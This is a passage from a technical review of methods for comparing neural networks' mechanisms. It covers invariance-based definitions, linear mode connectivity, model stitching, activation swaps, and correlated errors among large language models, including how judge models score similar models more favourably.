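The definition also depends only on whether a network is strictly invariant to a change, not on how much the change raises its loss. The two linear networks from the discussion of scale, which compute 0.99s + 0.01b and 0.01s + 0.99b, both have zero squared-error loss if shape and background always match in training. Randomizing the background raises the loss of the first to 0.0002 and that of the second to 1.96. Randomizing the shape instead swaps these losses. Neither network is strictly invariant to either change, so they count as mechanistically similar, even though they give opposite answers for every cow on sand.

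Ignoring any rise below 0.01 would fix this example. But many real networks lie in between. For example, the 100 BERT models from McCoy and colleagues relied on word overlap to very different degrees. Any single cut-off would divide them into two groups and discard the differences within each group.

A network's loss can stay the same even when its predictions change. On balanced data, where shape and background are already unrelated, G's error is 50%. Setting the background at random changes half of G's predictions but leaves its error at 50%, so G counts as invariant to the background, the only attribute it uses. Lubana and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing networks that have low loss on the original data. The problem can still affect a classifier that is wrong on a quarter of its test images, since an intervention could correct some errors and introduce as many others.

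They also state that testing one attribute at a time is enough, because a network that is invariant to two attributes separately must be invariant to changing both. Their proof assumes that an intervention leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, including inputs that another intervention has already altered. But their definition of invariance only requires equal average loss on the original data, so a network can meet it for each attribute separately and still not be invariant to changing both.

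Suppose shape, background and time of day all match the label in training, and a network predicts by majority vote among the three. If we change any one of them, the other two outvote it, so the error stays at zero and the network counts as invariant to each. If we randomize background and time of day independently in the same images, both match the wrong label in a quarter of the images, and the error rises to 25%.

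Comparing networks by their invariances is closer to prediction mismatch than it first appears. Lubana and colleagues informally describe the idea as altering an attribute and checking whether two models make the same predictions on the altered inputs, which is prediction mismatch measured on different data. On images with random backgrounds, the mismatch between F and G is 50%, which separates them as clearly as their sets of invariances do.

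The sets add information about which attribute each network depends on. Two copies of G have zero mismatch on any data, but their sets show that both will fail when the backgrounds change. For telling two networks apart, though, most of the improvement comes from the choice of inputs.

### Images with planted cues

To obtain networks with known mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues added artificial attributes, which they call cues, to three image collections:

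- In CIFAR-10, a box of 3 × 3 pixels appears at a position that depends on the class.
- In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the box's colour encodes the first digit of the class number and its position encodes the second.
- In a collection called Dominoes, each CIFAR-10 image is joined to a picture of clothing from the matching class of another dataset.

The cues are much easier to recognise than the objects, and networks tend to learn the simplest attribute that predicts the label. The researchers varied the share of training images that contained a cue and tested each network on four versions of the test images.

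| Test images | What high accuracy means |
|---|---|
| Cue present | The network can use the cue, the object or both |
| Cue removed | The network can recognise the object without help |
| Cue randomized | The network recognises the object and ignores a misleading cue |
| Image randomized, cue kept | The network follows the cue, because the label is now the cue's class |

The networks used two standard designs, VGG-13 and ResNet-18. Those trained without cues performed the same when the cue was randomized, while those trained with cues did much worse. The two groups were built to use different mechanisms and measurably do, which makes them suitable for testing other ways of comparing networks.

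### Straight paths between networks

Lubana and colleagues used these networks to ask whether differences in mechanism leave a trace in the weights. Write all the weights of a network as one long list θ. For two networks of the same design, every point on the straight path

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t between 0 and 1,

is also a network, whose loss we can measure. *BUMP* (2026) gives a common definition of the loss barrier, for two networks with about the same loss:

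barrier = max over t of L(θ(t)) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)].

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected. People often picture the loss as the height of a landscape above weight space. In this picture, linearly connected networks lie in the same basin, and a barrier is a ridge between basins.

A barrier can arise merely because the neurons are in a different order. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can output x by computing relu(x) − relu(−x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Its incoming and outgoing weights are both (1, −1). Swapping the neurons changes both to (−1, 1), but the network still computes the same function. Halfway between the two networks, every weight is zero, so the output is zero for every x.

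Researchers therefore reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before measuring the barrier. Finding the best order is intractable in general, so Lubana and colleagues used a greedy method that pairs the neurons with the most similar activations, one layer at a time.

They found no straight low-loss path between networks trained with and without cues, even after this matching. They did find curved paths with low loss on the data used to fit the curve, and they proved that a continuous low-loss path always exists if the networks are large enough. But the networks along these curves performed differently on the altered test sets, so they did not all share the same mechanism.

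From results of this kind, they conjecture that two trained networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for reordered neurons and other symmetries of the design.

The conjecture doesn't claim the converse, that a low barrier implies a shared mechanism, and F and G show that the converse is false. As linear networks, they have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights of every network on the straight path between them also add up to 1. If shape and background always match, all these networks fit the data perfectly, so there is no barrier between F and G even though their mechanisms are opposite. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that any two solutions of a linear system can be joined this way, whatever attributes they use.

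### What the proof covers

The conjecture has been proved only in a restricted setting, and even there the theorem proves an implication in a different direction. It applies to networks that fit the training data perfectly and have one hidden layer, with an output equal to the average of relu(wⱼ·x) over all neurons j.

The main step is to show that the loss can stay at zero along a straight path only if each neuron is active for the same inputs in both networks. Suppose that, for one image, a neuron's weighted input is 4 in one network and −2 in the other. Its activations are 4 and 0, which average 2. Halfway along the path, its weighted input is 1, so its activation is 1 instead of 2. Other neurons can't make up the difference, because a ReLU's output at the midpoint is never more than the average of its outputs at the two ends, and every neuron contributes to the network's output with a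 positive sign. The network's output is therefore too low, and the loss rises.

Lubana and colleagues measure an attribute's complexity by how many straight pieces a network needs to separate its classes. They argue that networks relying on attributes of different complexity have neurons that are active for different shares of the inputs, so reordering the neurons cannot make the networks match. Such networks therefore cannot be linearly connected.

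The conjecture is the converse of this theorem. It claims that if there is a barrier between two networks, they have different mechanisms. Proving this here would require showing that networks with the same mechanism can always be matched. The appendix explains that two networks can be joined if their neurons are active for the same inputs, but it doesn't prove that networks with the same mechanism always meet this condition.

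The theorem also does not cover pairs such as F and G, whose attributes are equally simple. Lubana and colleagues think such pairs are unlikely in practice because gradient descent would learn all equally simple attributes at the same time.

A small experiment supports both directions. It used networks with 512 hidden neurons, trained on artificial data with one attribute that a single straight cut could separate and a harder one of complexity 4. Networks that relied on different attributes could not be connected, even after matching. Two networks that both learned the harder attribute from different seeds could be connected, but only after matching.

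The evidence from image networks is observational. The researchers trained networks on images with cues and then fine-tuned them on images without them. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original on data with cues, and the two responded similarly to the altered test sets. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network no longer depended on the cue.

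A barrier also appeared at every learning rate when all the original training images had carried a cue. Those networks had learned nothing about the objects, so fine-tuning had to build a new mechanism. This case is more convincing than the one with a large learning rate, because large steps can change the mechanism but also move the weights further, and distance alone may produce a barrier.

### Separate basins in language models

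Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar pattern in networks without planted cues. From McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, they took the five best and the five worst on examples with misleading word overlap, and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along straight lines between the models' weights. They found barriers of higher loss between good and bad models, but not between models in the same group.

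The convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the path, served as the distance between each pair of the 100 models. It detects a bump in the loss even if the bump lies in a dip and is no higher than the two ends of the path. Grouping the models by this distance gave two clusters. A model's cluster predicted its accuracy on examples with misleading word overlap much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Sharpness measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change.

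Models in the better cluster also used a shortcut, tending to assume that a sentence entails any complete clause within it. This mistake requires some grasp of grammar, whereas models in the other cluster treated sentences more like unordered sets of words. The clusters therefore favour different shortcuts, which fits the idea of different mechanisms better than a simple split into good and bad models.

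Clusters also appeared on two other tasks. Among models that classify whether two questions mean the same thing, cluster membership strongly predicted performance on questions with rearranged words. Among models that classify whether a sentence is grammatical, those outside the main cluster were extremely rare. During training, models near the boundary between clusters sometimes drifted into the larger one, while models near the centre of a cluster moved further in.

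These results matter because the barrier comes from familiar data. Labelled MNLI examples and access to the weights are enough to find the clusters, without HANS or even the idea of word overlap. As with distances between hidden layers, though, the barrier doesn't show which cluster is better.

However, the clusters also differed significantly in accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, and Juneja and colleagues concede that the clustering could be related to that difference instead. The split is also not absolute, since models nearer the boundary of a cluster behaved a little more like those on the other side. Finally, the distance between two models' weights gave similar results to the convexity gap, which suggests that the barrier itself may not be essential, at least for models that start from the same pretrained weights.

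The researchers also tried to match neurons within each of BERT's attention heads, and the best order the algorithm found was the existing one. The barriers are therefore unlikely to come from reordered neurons, although a better search might find a reordering that removes them.

Lubana and colleagues learned of this study during their own work and cite it as support for their conjecture. The results fit the conjecture because models separated by a barrier behaved differently on shifted data. But nobody altered the attributes one by one to find each model's set of invariances.

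### Other causes of barriers

According to later work, a barrier can arise for several reasons that have no obvious connection with mechanism. The simplest is a difference in the scale of the weights. For example, a network that computes w₂w₁x outputs x whether its weights are (10, 0.1) or (0.1, 10), but halfway between them the weights are (5.05, 5.05) and the output is about 25.5x. Replacing 10 with a larger number, and 0.1 with its reciprocal, can make the barrier as high as we like.

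Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, use continuous symmetries of this type to derive cases where the barrier is unbounded. These cases refute the conjecture if it allows only for reordering and covers every possible minimum. Lubana and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their main statement allows for all symmetries of the design. They also argue that ordinary training rarely produces such lopsided weights, partly because the usual penalty on large weights keeps the layers balanced.

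Shared training history also matters. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats an experiment that trains one network for k epochs (passes through the data), copies it, and trains the copies separately. The average loss along the path between the finished copies fell as k increased. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connections typically require either shared early training or matched neurons. A barrier may therefore show that two runs separated early. A network could also develop its mechanism early in training, so both explanations could be true.

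*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) models the height of the barrier using the distance between the weights and the curvature of the loss, and finds that a close prediction requires both. The networks' width also affects the barrier. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), earlier studies had to widen ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and VGG-16 by a factor of 4 before matching the neurons by their weights removed the barrier. In the paper's own experiments, widening the networks steadily improved the merged network even without matching, until it performed as well as the originals.

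These results cast some doubt on the conjecture. If a barrier remains between two normal-sized copies of ResNet-20 that differ only in their random seed, the conjecture implies that they use different attributes, unless the search missed a better match. The copies may differ in this way, as the BERT models did, but it would be surprising if widening the networks were enough to give them all the same mechanism.

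Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies of a network from the same initial weights on separate parts of the data. Whether a barrier appeared depended on the learning rate and the number of images processed per training step. Two ResNets or two VGG networks could have a barrier between them despite scoring as highly similar, and simpler networks could be connected even when they were nearly orthogonal. But networks in the same basin made the same mistakes more often than networks in different basins, so connectivity gave some information about behaviour.

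None of these studies tested whether the networks on either side of a barrier shared their invariances, so they don't refute the conjecture. Refuting it would require two trained networks with the same mechanism and a barrier that no matching removes. This is hard to show outside artificial data, because a defender could reply that the networks differ in some untested attribute or that a better match exists.

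Some researchers already treat the link between mode connectivity and mechanistic similarity as established. *Exploring End-to-end Differentiable Neural Charged Particle Tracking* (2024) cites Lubana and colleagues, among others, as having demonstrated it, and takes high loss on straight paths as a sign of low mechanistic similarity. But mode connectivity itself is still poorly understood. Yunis (2026) writes in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that it "defies explanation entirely".

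### Removing a shortcut by fine-tuning

A common remedy for shortcuts is to fine-tune the network on a small dataset that doesn't contain them. Lubana and colleagues tested whether this changes the network's mechanism by training ResNet-18 on 47,500 images, some with cues, and then fine-tuning it on 2,500 images without cues. The table gives the accuracies for CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original training images had a cue. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

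| Method | Cue removed | Cue present | Cue randomized | Image randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
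| Training from scratch on the 2,500 images | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.69% |

Ordinary fine-tuning does slightly better than the researchers' own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, on images without a cue. But the ordinary network still relies on the cue when one is present. Its accuracy drops to 23.6% when the cue points to the wrong class, and when the object is swapped but the cue stays, it predicts the cue's class 83.4% of the time.

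Connectivity-based fine-tuning minimises the sum of three losses:

- The usual classification loss on the clean images makes the network learn the right labels.
- A barrier loss picks a random point on the straight path back to the original network, usually near the middle, and pushes the loss there, on images with cues, towards 1.
- An invariance loss takes the average activations of the last hidden layer for each class, and pulls the averages for images with and without cues together.

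The comparison is slightly uneven because the barrier and invariance losses also use the original images with cues, whereas the other methods fine-tune only on clean images. Some of the advantage may come from this extra data.

Lubana and colleagues present the method's success as further support for the link between barriers and mechanisms. Their experiments with parts of the method removed give a more mixed picture. These are the results without the barrier loss, again with cues in 60% of the original images:

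| Dataset and method | Cue removed | Cue present | Cue randomized | Image randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
| CIFAR-10, no barrier loss | 75.8% | 93% | 69.3% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100, full method | 42.7% | 65.0% | 36.4% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100, no barrier loss | 44.7% | 99.8% | 17.5% | 81.6% |

Without the barrier loss, the network still reached 69.3% on CIFAR-10 with randomized cues, so the barrier can't account for most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, however, leaving out the barrier loss gave results close to those of ordinary fine-tuning, so the barrier was essential there.

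Without the invariance loss, the network sometimes learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated. On Dominoes, this version correctly classified 74.2% of images without a cue but only 40.4% of images with a correct cue. Forcing a barrier therefore changed the network's mechanism, but not necessarily to the desired one.

The researchers describe the resulting networks as completely invariant to the cues. This is nearly true on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 even the network trained with the full method was right more often with a cue (65.0%) than without one (42.7%). When 90% of the original CIFAR-100 images had a cue, the network still predicted the cue's class on 46.0% of randomized images. The strict definition does not distinguish such a network from one that follows the cue completely, since neither is invariant to it.

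The paper doesn't report prediction mismatch for these networks, so it doesn't directly test whether mismatch would have missed the difference. Given their accuracies on CIFAR-10, the network from ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate and the one from connectivity-based fine-tuning could disagree on anywhere from 1.6% to 50.2% of images without a cue, but they must disagree on at least 74% of images with the object randomized. The paper also reports no CCA or CKA scores in its main text or appendices, so it doesn't show whether comparing the hidden layers on ordinary images would have revealed which network still followed the cue.

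## Comparing networks by joining their layers

A straight path between two networks blends their weights at every layer. Model stitching keeps both sets of weights as they are and joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a sender, which supplies the early layers, and a receiver, which supplies the later ones. Freeze the weights of both.
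2. Insert a small map between them, usually a linear one.
3. Train only the map, usually on the receiver's task with the correct labels.
4. Compare the joined network's test error with the receiver's own.

If r(x) is the sender's activation vector for input x, R stands for the receiver's remaining layers and L is the test loss, then

stitching penalty = min over maps T of L(R(T(r(x)))) − L(receiver).

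A penalty near zero means the receiver performs about as well with the sender's representation as with its own. The map has to be simple because a complex one could learn the task itself. For image networks, the map is usually a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same small matrix at every position of the activation grid.

### The first joined networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). Their receiver was AlexNet, an early image network with 43% error on ImageNet. They tried three senders, one trained on ImageNet, one on photographs of places, and one on a mixture of the two. The table gives the joined network's error on ImageNet.

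| Joined at convolutional layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | Trained on both | Trained on places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a trained map, the error was above 99%, because the channels of two networks don't correspond. With a trained map, the first two layers were interchangeable in every case, but the fifth layer of the places network was a poor substitute. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers encode images in a generic way and later layers are more specific to the task.

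### What stitching adds to CCA and CKA

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, argue that stitching corrects a fault of CKA and similar scores, which can fall when a layer gains neurons that the network does not use. A stitching map can give those neurons zero weight, so the penalty stays at zero. For example, the variant of F that stores the background without using it has a hidden layer that can replace F's with no penalty.

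The penalty can also be read directly, since a penalty of 3 points means the receiver loses 3 points of accuracy when the other network's early layers replace its own. Unlike a symmetric score, the penalty can also show that the effect depends on the direction of the swap. A good representation may improve a weak receiver even when the reverse swap does harm.

The two approaches are still related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA.

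### Different seeds, data and objectives

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. They first compared pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initialization, including ResNets of several widths and depths and a vision transformer. Joining the two networks raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points at every layer they tried. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results.

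Bansal and colleagues then compared networks trained with different objectives. Self-supervised networks learn their representation from unlabelled images, and only a simple classifier on top uses labels. They joined three such networks to an ordinary ImageNet network, with a penalty of at most about 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points, although CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer.

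Training on coarser or partly random labels did surprisingly little harm to a network's early layers. One network learned only to separate animals from objects, and others trained on CIFAR-10 labels of which 10% or 50% were random. The first half of each network's layers worked as well in a standard network as the standard network's own first half. Only the layers from a network trained on entirely random labels did worse.

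Training on more data improved the representation in a way that other networks could use. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. Yet CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as 0 in some layers, which would suggest the networks had little in common.

As a control, the researchers used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the map was not simply learning the task. Trained networks were easy to join, and the researchers took this as evidence of a shared representation. They reasoned that networks with very different internals could not be joined at every layer.

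Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, soon raised doubts about stitching when they found that late layers of a small ResNet could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. If stitching recovered the receiver's usual representation, a distant layer should fit badly. They suggested that the map instead produces other activations that happen to give the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that methods that do well functionally can fail to identify corresponding layers, and recommends training the map to reproduce the receiver's own activations instead.

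### Joining networks that use different attributes

None of these experiments used networks known to rely on different attributes. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built such networks using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the main dataset, each digit had its own colour, so the label could be determined from either the digit or the colour. The training sets broke this link in different ways. One network was trained to identify digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, another to identify the colour in the same kind of image, and a third on patches of colour alone.

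The receiver was the network that had learned to name digits. The researchers trained and tested the map on the main dataset, where colour and digit match. The table shows average accuracies when the networks were joined before the first residual block (a group of layers in a ResNet).

| Sender | Accuracy on its own | Joined to the digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Network trained on matching colours and digits | 99.9% | 99.9% |
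| Colour network, random digits present | 100% | 99.9% |
| Colour network, no digits present | 68.6% | 99.9% |

By the usual standard, all the senders are compatible with the digit network, including those that learned only colour. The joined networks also stayed above the receiver's own accuracy of 97.8% at the four later places where the researchers joined them.

Even joining the digit network to itself raised its accuracy, so the map does more than align two representations. It probably used colour, which the early layers still carry and which predicts the label perfectly here. An early layer can pass on information that the network later ignores, so this result, taken alone, could mean that the colour networks had passed on the digit's shape.

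Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits. They joined a colour network to a receiver trained on grey digits, and trained and tested the map between them on plain patches of colour. The joined network classified every patch correctly at every layer, whereas the receiver's accuracy on its own digits was 99.0%. The patches contained no shapes, so the map must have turned each colour into activations that the receiver classifies as a digit.

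Joining also worked in more extreme cases. The researchers replaced the sender with random vectors, one cluster per class, and fed them into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was only 4.8% when the vectors entered before the first block, but at least 96.6% from the third block on, compared with the network's usual 76.1% on photographs. The researchers also joined an ImageNet network to one trained on birdsong, pairing ten kinds of photograph with ten kinds of bird. The joined network reached 88.4% accuracy when the join was just before the final classifier, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on its own task.

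Smith and colleagues conclude that successful stitching does not show that two networks capture the same information. Failed stitching is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a suitable map. For instance, the early layers of an ImageNet network trained on pictures with misleading textures could not replace those of an ordinary one, but this may only reflect the first network's lower accuracy.

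### Why the map can translate one attribute into another

This probably happens because networks group their activations by class, and a linear map can move the groups. Suppose that the sender's activations for k classes lie close to k centres m₁, …, m_k, and that the receiver predicts class c whenever its activations are close to a point v_c. If the sender's centres span k − 1 dimensions, a linear map plus a constant can send every m_c to v_c. For ten classes, that takes only nine dimensions. The argument holds regardless of which attribute put an image in its group.

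The pairing of groups is also arbitrary. Smith and colleagues joined a digit network to itself and trained the map on shifted labels, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked well in the later layers, where the map learned to replace each digit's representation with that of the next digit.

They tested the explanation by spreading out the random clusters. For a receiver trained on grey digits, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% as they doubled the clusters' radius. The explanation predicts a drop, but this one is small, and more overlap between classes would make any classifier less accurate.

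Clustering also weakens the control with untrained senders. Plain colours remain easy to separate after passing through random weights, and an untrained sender joined to a digit network classified the colour patches perfectly at every layer. The control used by Bansal and colleagues is informative only when the task is hard enough for random layers to mix up the classes.

The shape and background networks show the problem on familiar data. F's hidden neuron holds s and G's holds b. Joining F's neuron to G's output gives 100% accuracy on the training images, one point more than G achieves alone. Joining G's neuron to F's output gives 99%, a penalty of one point. On balanced images this penalty rises to 50 points, so whether stitching detects the difference depends on the test data.

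### Training the map on inputs the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, first tested whether a different training target for the map would solve the problem. They trained the sender on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose colour revealed the class, and it was barely better than chance on ordinary images. They trained the receiver on ordinary CIFAR-10. They then trained maps to predict the correct labels, to copy the receiver's output probabilities, or to reproduce its activations at one or several layers. All the maps gave high similarity in the deep layers.

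Their remedy changes the images used to train the map. For each image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations are almost the same as for x. The resulting image, x′, may still produce quite different activations in the receiver. They then train the map to make the joined network respond to x′ as the receiver does, and test it on normal images.

When F is the sender and G is the receiver, images that produce the same activation in F's neuron have the same shape but can have any background. If those backgrounds are random, G's predictions on the images are unrelated to s, so no map from F's neuron can reproduce those predictions. Agreement between the joined network and G drops from 99% to about 50%, and finding this drop doesn't require knowing that the background was the shortcut.

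In the experiments, similarity between the shortcut network and the normal one quickly fell to chance, except when the map was trained on the correct labels. This exception is expected because x and x′ have the same label and nearly the same activations in the sender, so training on one is like training on the other. It also indicates that the adjusted images still contained the information the sender uses.

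Using this method, Athanasiadis and colleagues also found clear differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image, whereas previous stitching studies had found the two kinds similar. The resistant networks were more similar to one another than ordinary networks were to one another.

The test still depends on what the sender's layer stores. If F kept the background in an unused neuron, the adjusted images would have to preserve it, and the map could pass it on to G. The adjusted images also begin as noise, so a receiver may respond to them in ways that hardly matter for real photographs. The researchers point out that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check the scores against. They also tested only image classifiers.

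### Swapping activations in both directions

Stitching replaces the receiver's whole activation vector. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces only a part of it and requires the exchange to work in both directions. Each network gets its own trained rotation Q, which arranges its activations so that the first d coordinates hold what drives its behaviour and the rest hold everything else. A swap takes those d coordinates from a source network and puts them into a target network:

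h_new = Q_target⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_target h_target + D Q_source h_source],

where D keeps the first d coordinates and sets the others to zero. (If the networks have different widths, D also adjusts the length.) The target network continues from h_new, and training adjusts the rotations until its output is what the swapped information should produce. The training includes swaps between two inputs to the same network. The score is the accuracy on new swaps in whichever direction works worst.

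Grant's main test used small networks that count. Each sequence shows between 1 and 20 items, then a signal, and the network must produce as many tokens as there were items. If the source has received seven items and the target three, a successful swap makes the target produce seven tokens. Every network was more than 99.99% accurate before the test.

Swaps worked well between recurrent networks with different seeds, all of which carry a running count in their hidden state. Swaps failed between recurrent networks and two-layer transformers, even though both give the same answers. Earlier work had found that these transformers recompute the count from the previous tokens at every step, so changing their hidden state at one step doesn't change the count they use at the next. Grant argues that CKA overestimates the similarity of these hidden states because it cannot detect this difference in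 procedure.

One direct comparison of swaps with stitching used pairs of recurrent networks. Stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, which passes on only two dimensions, while the swaps needed about four. Grant's explanation is that a stitching map only has to produce one activation vector that works for each answer, and may build it from directions the sender does not use. A swap has to work alongside the target's remaining activity.

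Swaps within one network also help to distinguish information the network uses from information it only stores. Suppose a network holds both s and b but predicts from s. On images where the two match, a stitching map could read b from this network and lose nothing. But if we replace only the background coordinate of a camel on sand with that of a cow on grass, the network still predicts "camel". Training the rotations would penalise swapping only that coordinate, because the prediction should have changed. The penalty discourages such choices but does not rule them out, and Grant acknowledges that some irrelevant activity may remain in the swapped part.

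There is little evidence from larger models so far. Grant fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to be toxic or nontoxic, using three seeds for each. Swaps between toxic models worked better than swaps between toxic and nontoxic ones, but nontoxic models were not significantly more compatible with each other than with toxic models.

A perfect swap score also would not prove that two networks rely on the same attribute. If we put F's hidden value into G, G makes the same prediction as F, and the reverse swap works equally well, even on balanced images. The swap tests only what the later layers do with a hidden value, not how the earlier layers computed it.

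Grant's method can also test a variable chosen in advance, such as the count. Recurrent networks trained to report the number of items, the number rounded to a multiple of three, or the remainder after division by four all held a single numerical variable, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than swaps within one network. If we chose shape as the variable for F and G, a swap from G on balanced images would transfer the right shape only half the time. This would reveal the difference between F and G, but we would have to suspect that shape mattered before we could test for it.

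## Shared errors and shared representations in large pretrained models

Stitching and swapping activations require access to a network's weights. Many companies keep the weights of their large language models private, so researchers usually compare these models by their answers. Most studies use multiple-choice questions because a choice among fixed options can be treated like a predicted class.

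### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a score called CAPA that subtracts this expected agreement. It extends an earlier score, error consistency, which counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they choose different wrong answers. CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

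CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The observed agreement c_obs is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. For one question, this is the sum over the options of p₁ × p₂, and c_obs averages it over all questions. The expected agreement is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)·m,

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). The second term assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

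Suppose two models always put all their probability on one option and are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Then c_exp = 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. CAPA is 0.42 if they agree on 80% of the questions and about 0 if they agree on 65%.

CAPA also depends on the models' confidence. A model that gives 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of three others on every question has an observed agreement with itself of 0.52 and an expected agreement of 0.52, so its CAPA with itself is 0. A model that is always certain would have a CAPA of 1 with itself, provided it makes at least one error. Higher CAPA between better models could therefore partly reflect greater confidence. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other similarity measures, so confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

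### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Goel and colleagues took 130 language models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard and sorted them into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, so that copies and closely related models would not account for the result. On two collections of difficult questions, CAPA rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

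*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

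Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

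Picking wrong answers at random is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure and CAPA treat all wrong answers alike, although more accurate models may choose nearly correct ones more often.

Mistakes in the answer key would also make agreement on errors rise with accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions, and two models otherwise err independently and at random. If each knows the true answer to 60% of the questions, they agree on about 36% of the questions that the key marks wrong for both. If each knows 90%, they agree on about 73%, because both models answered most of those questions correctly and the key is wrong. Shared errors on real benchmarks may have several causes, and the agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

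### When one model judges another

Developers increasingly use one language model, the judge, to grade the answers of another. If the judge grades multiple-choice questions using its own answers as the key, the other model's judged accuracy is one minus its prediction mismatch with the judge.

For example, suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and a model on 60%, and both are right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge wrongly marks the model correct on another 9% of all questions. The judged accuracy is then 64%, four points too high. If they chose the same wrong answer on only a third of the questions they both miss, the judged accuracy would be 60%, which happens to be correct.

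On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot reward a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions, both with and without answer options. Nine judge models marked the written answers as right or wrong without seeing a reference solution. The researchers computed similarity (CAPA) from the multiple-choice versions. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it judged averaged 0.84. After they controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41%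 on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

These are correlations. To show that similarity causes the higher scores, someone would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

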